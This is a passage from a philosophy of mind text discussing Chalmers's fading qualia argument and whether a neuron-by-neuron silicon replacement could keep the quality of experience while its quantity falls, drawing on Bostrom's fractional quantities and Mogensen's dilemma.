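The exception is a flip that reduces the quantity of experience to zero. If the switch controls the last tenth of the brain, the patient goes from seeing bright red to having no experience. But then no one is left to notice the loss, so the patient is never wrong about his present experience.

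Chalmers could object that it is suspicious to posit a quantity of experience that nobody can detect, from inside or outside, just to keep absent qualia possible. If this quantity depended on some unknown detail of brain chemistry, it might vary between 0.2 and 1 all day in everyone without anyone finding out. Bostrom has a partial defence, since he introduced fractional quantities for reasons unrelated to Chalmers's argument. But those reasons support a quantity that depends on reliability and insulation rather than on living tissue.

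### What the principle leaves open

According to the principle of organizational invariance, every functional isomorph of a conscious system has *qualitatively* identical experiences. Joe satisfies this principle even if he has only half as much experience as Dave, and so does every other system in the series that still has some experience. If the quantity of experience reaches zero only when the last neuron is replaced, Robot is the only exception to the principle among 100 billion isomorphs of Dave.

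Chalmers also states the principle more strongly, saying that a system's organization will "fully determine any conscious experiences that arise". If this includes how much experience arises, then Joe is an exception too. But the fading argument does not support a principle about quantity, because it depends on what people can know about their experience by introspection, and they cannot know its quantity this way.

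This matters even if one accepts the first half of Mogensen's dilemma and agrees that Robot is conscious. Suppose the quantity of experience falls steadily from 1 in Dave to 0.01 in Robot, while its quality stays the same. Experience never vanishes, nobody is wrong about how red the uniforms look, and all five of Chalmers's premises can be true. Robot then satisfies the principle even though it has only a hundredth of Dave's experience. One needs a further reason to conclude that Robot has as much experience as Dave, such as Bostrom's suggestion that quantity depends on how reliably a system's parts work, together with the assumption that silicon can support experience.
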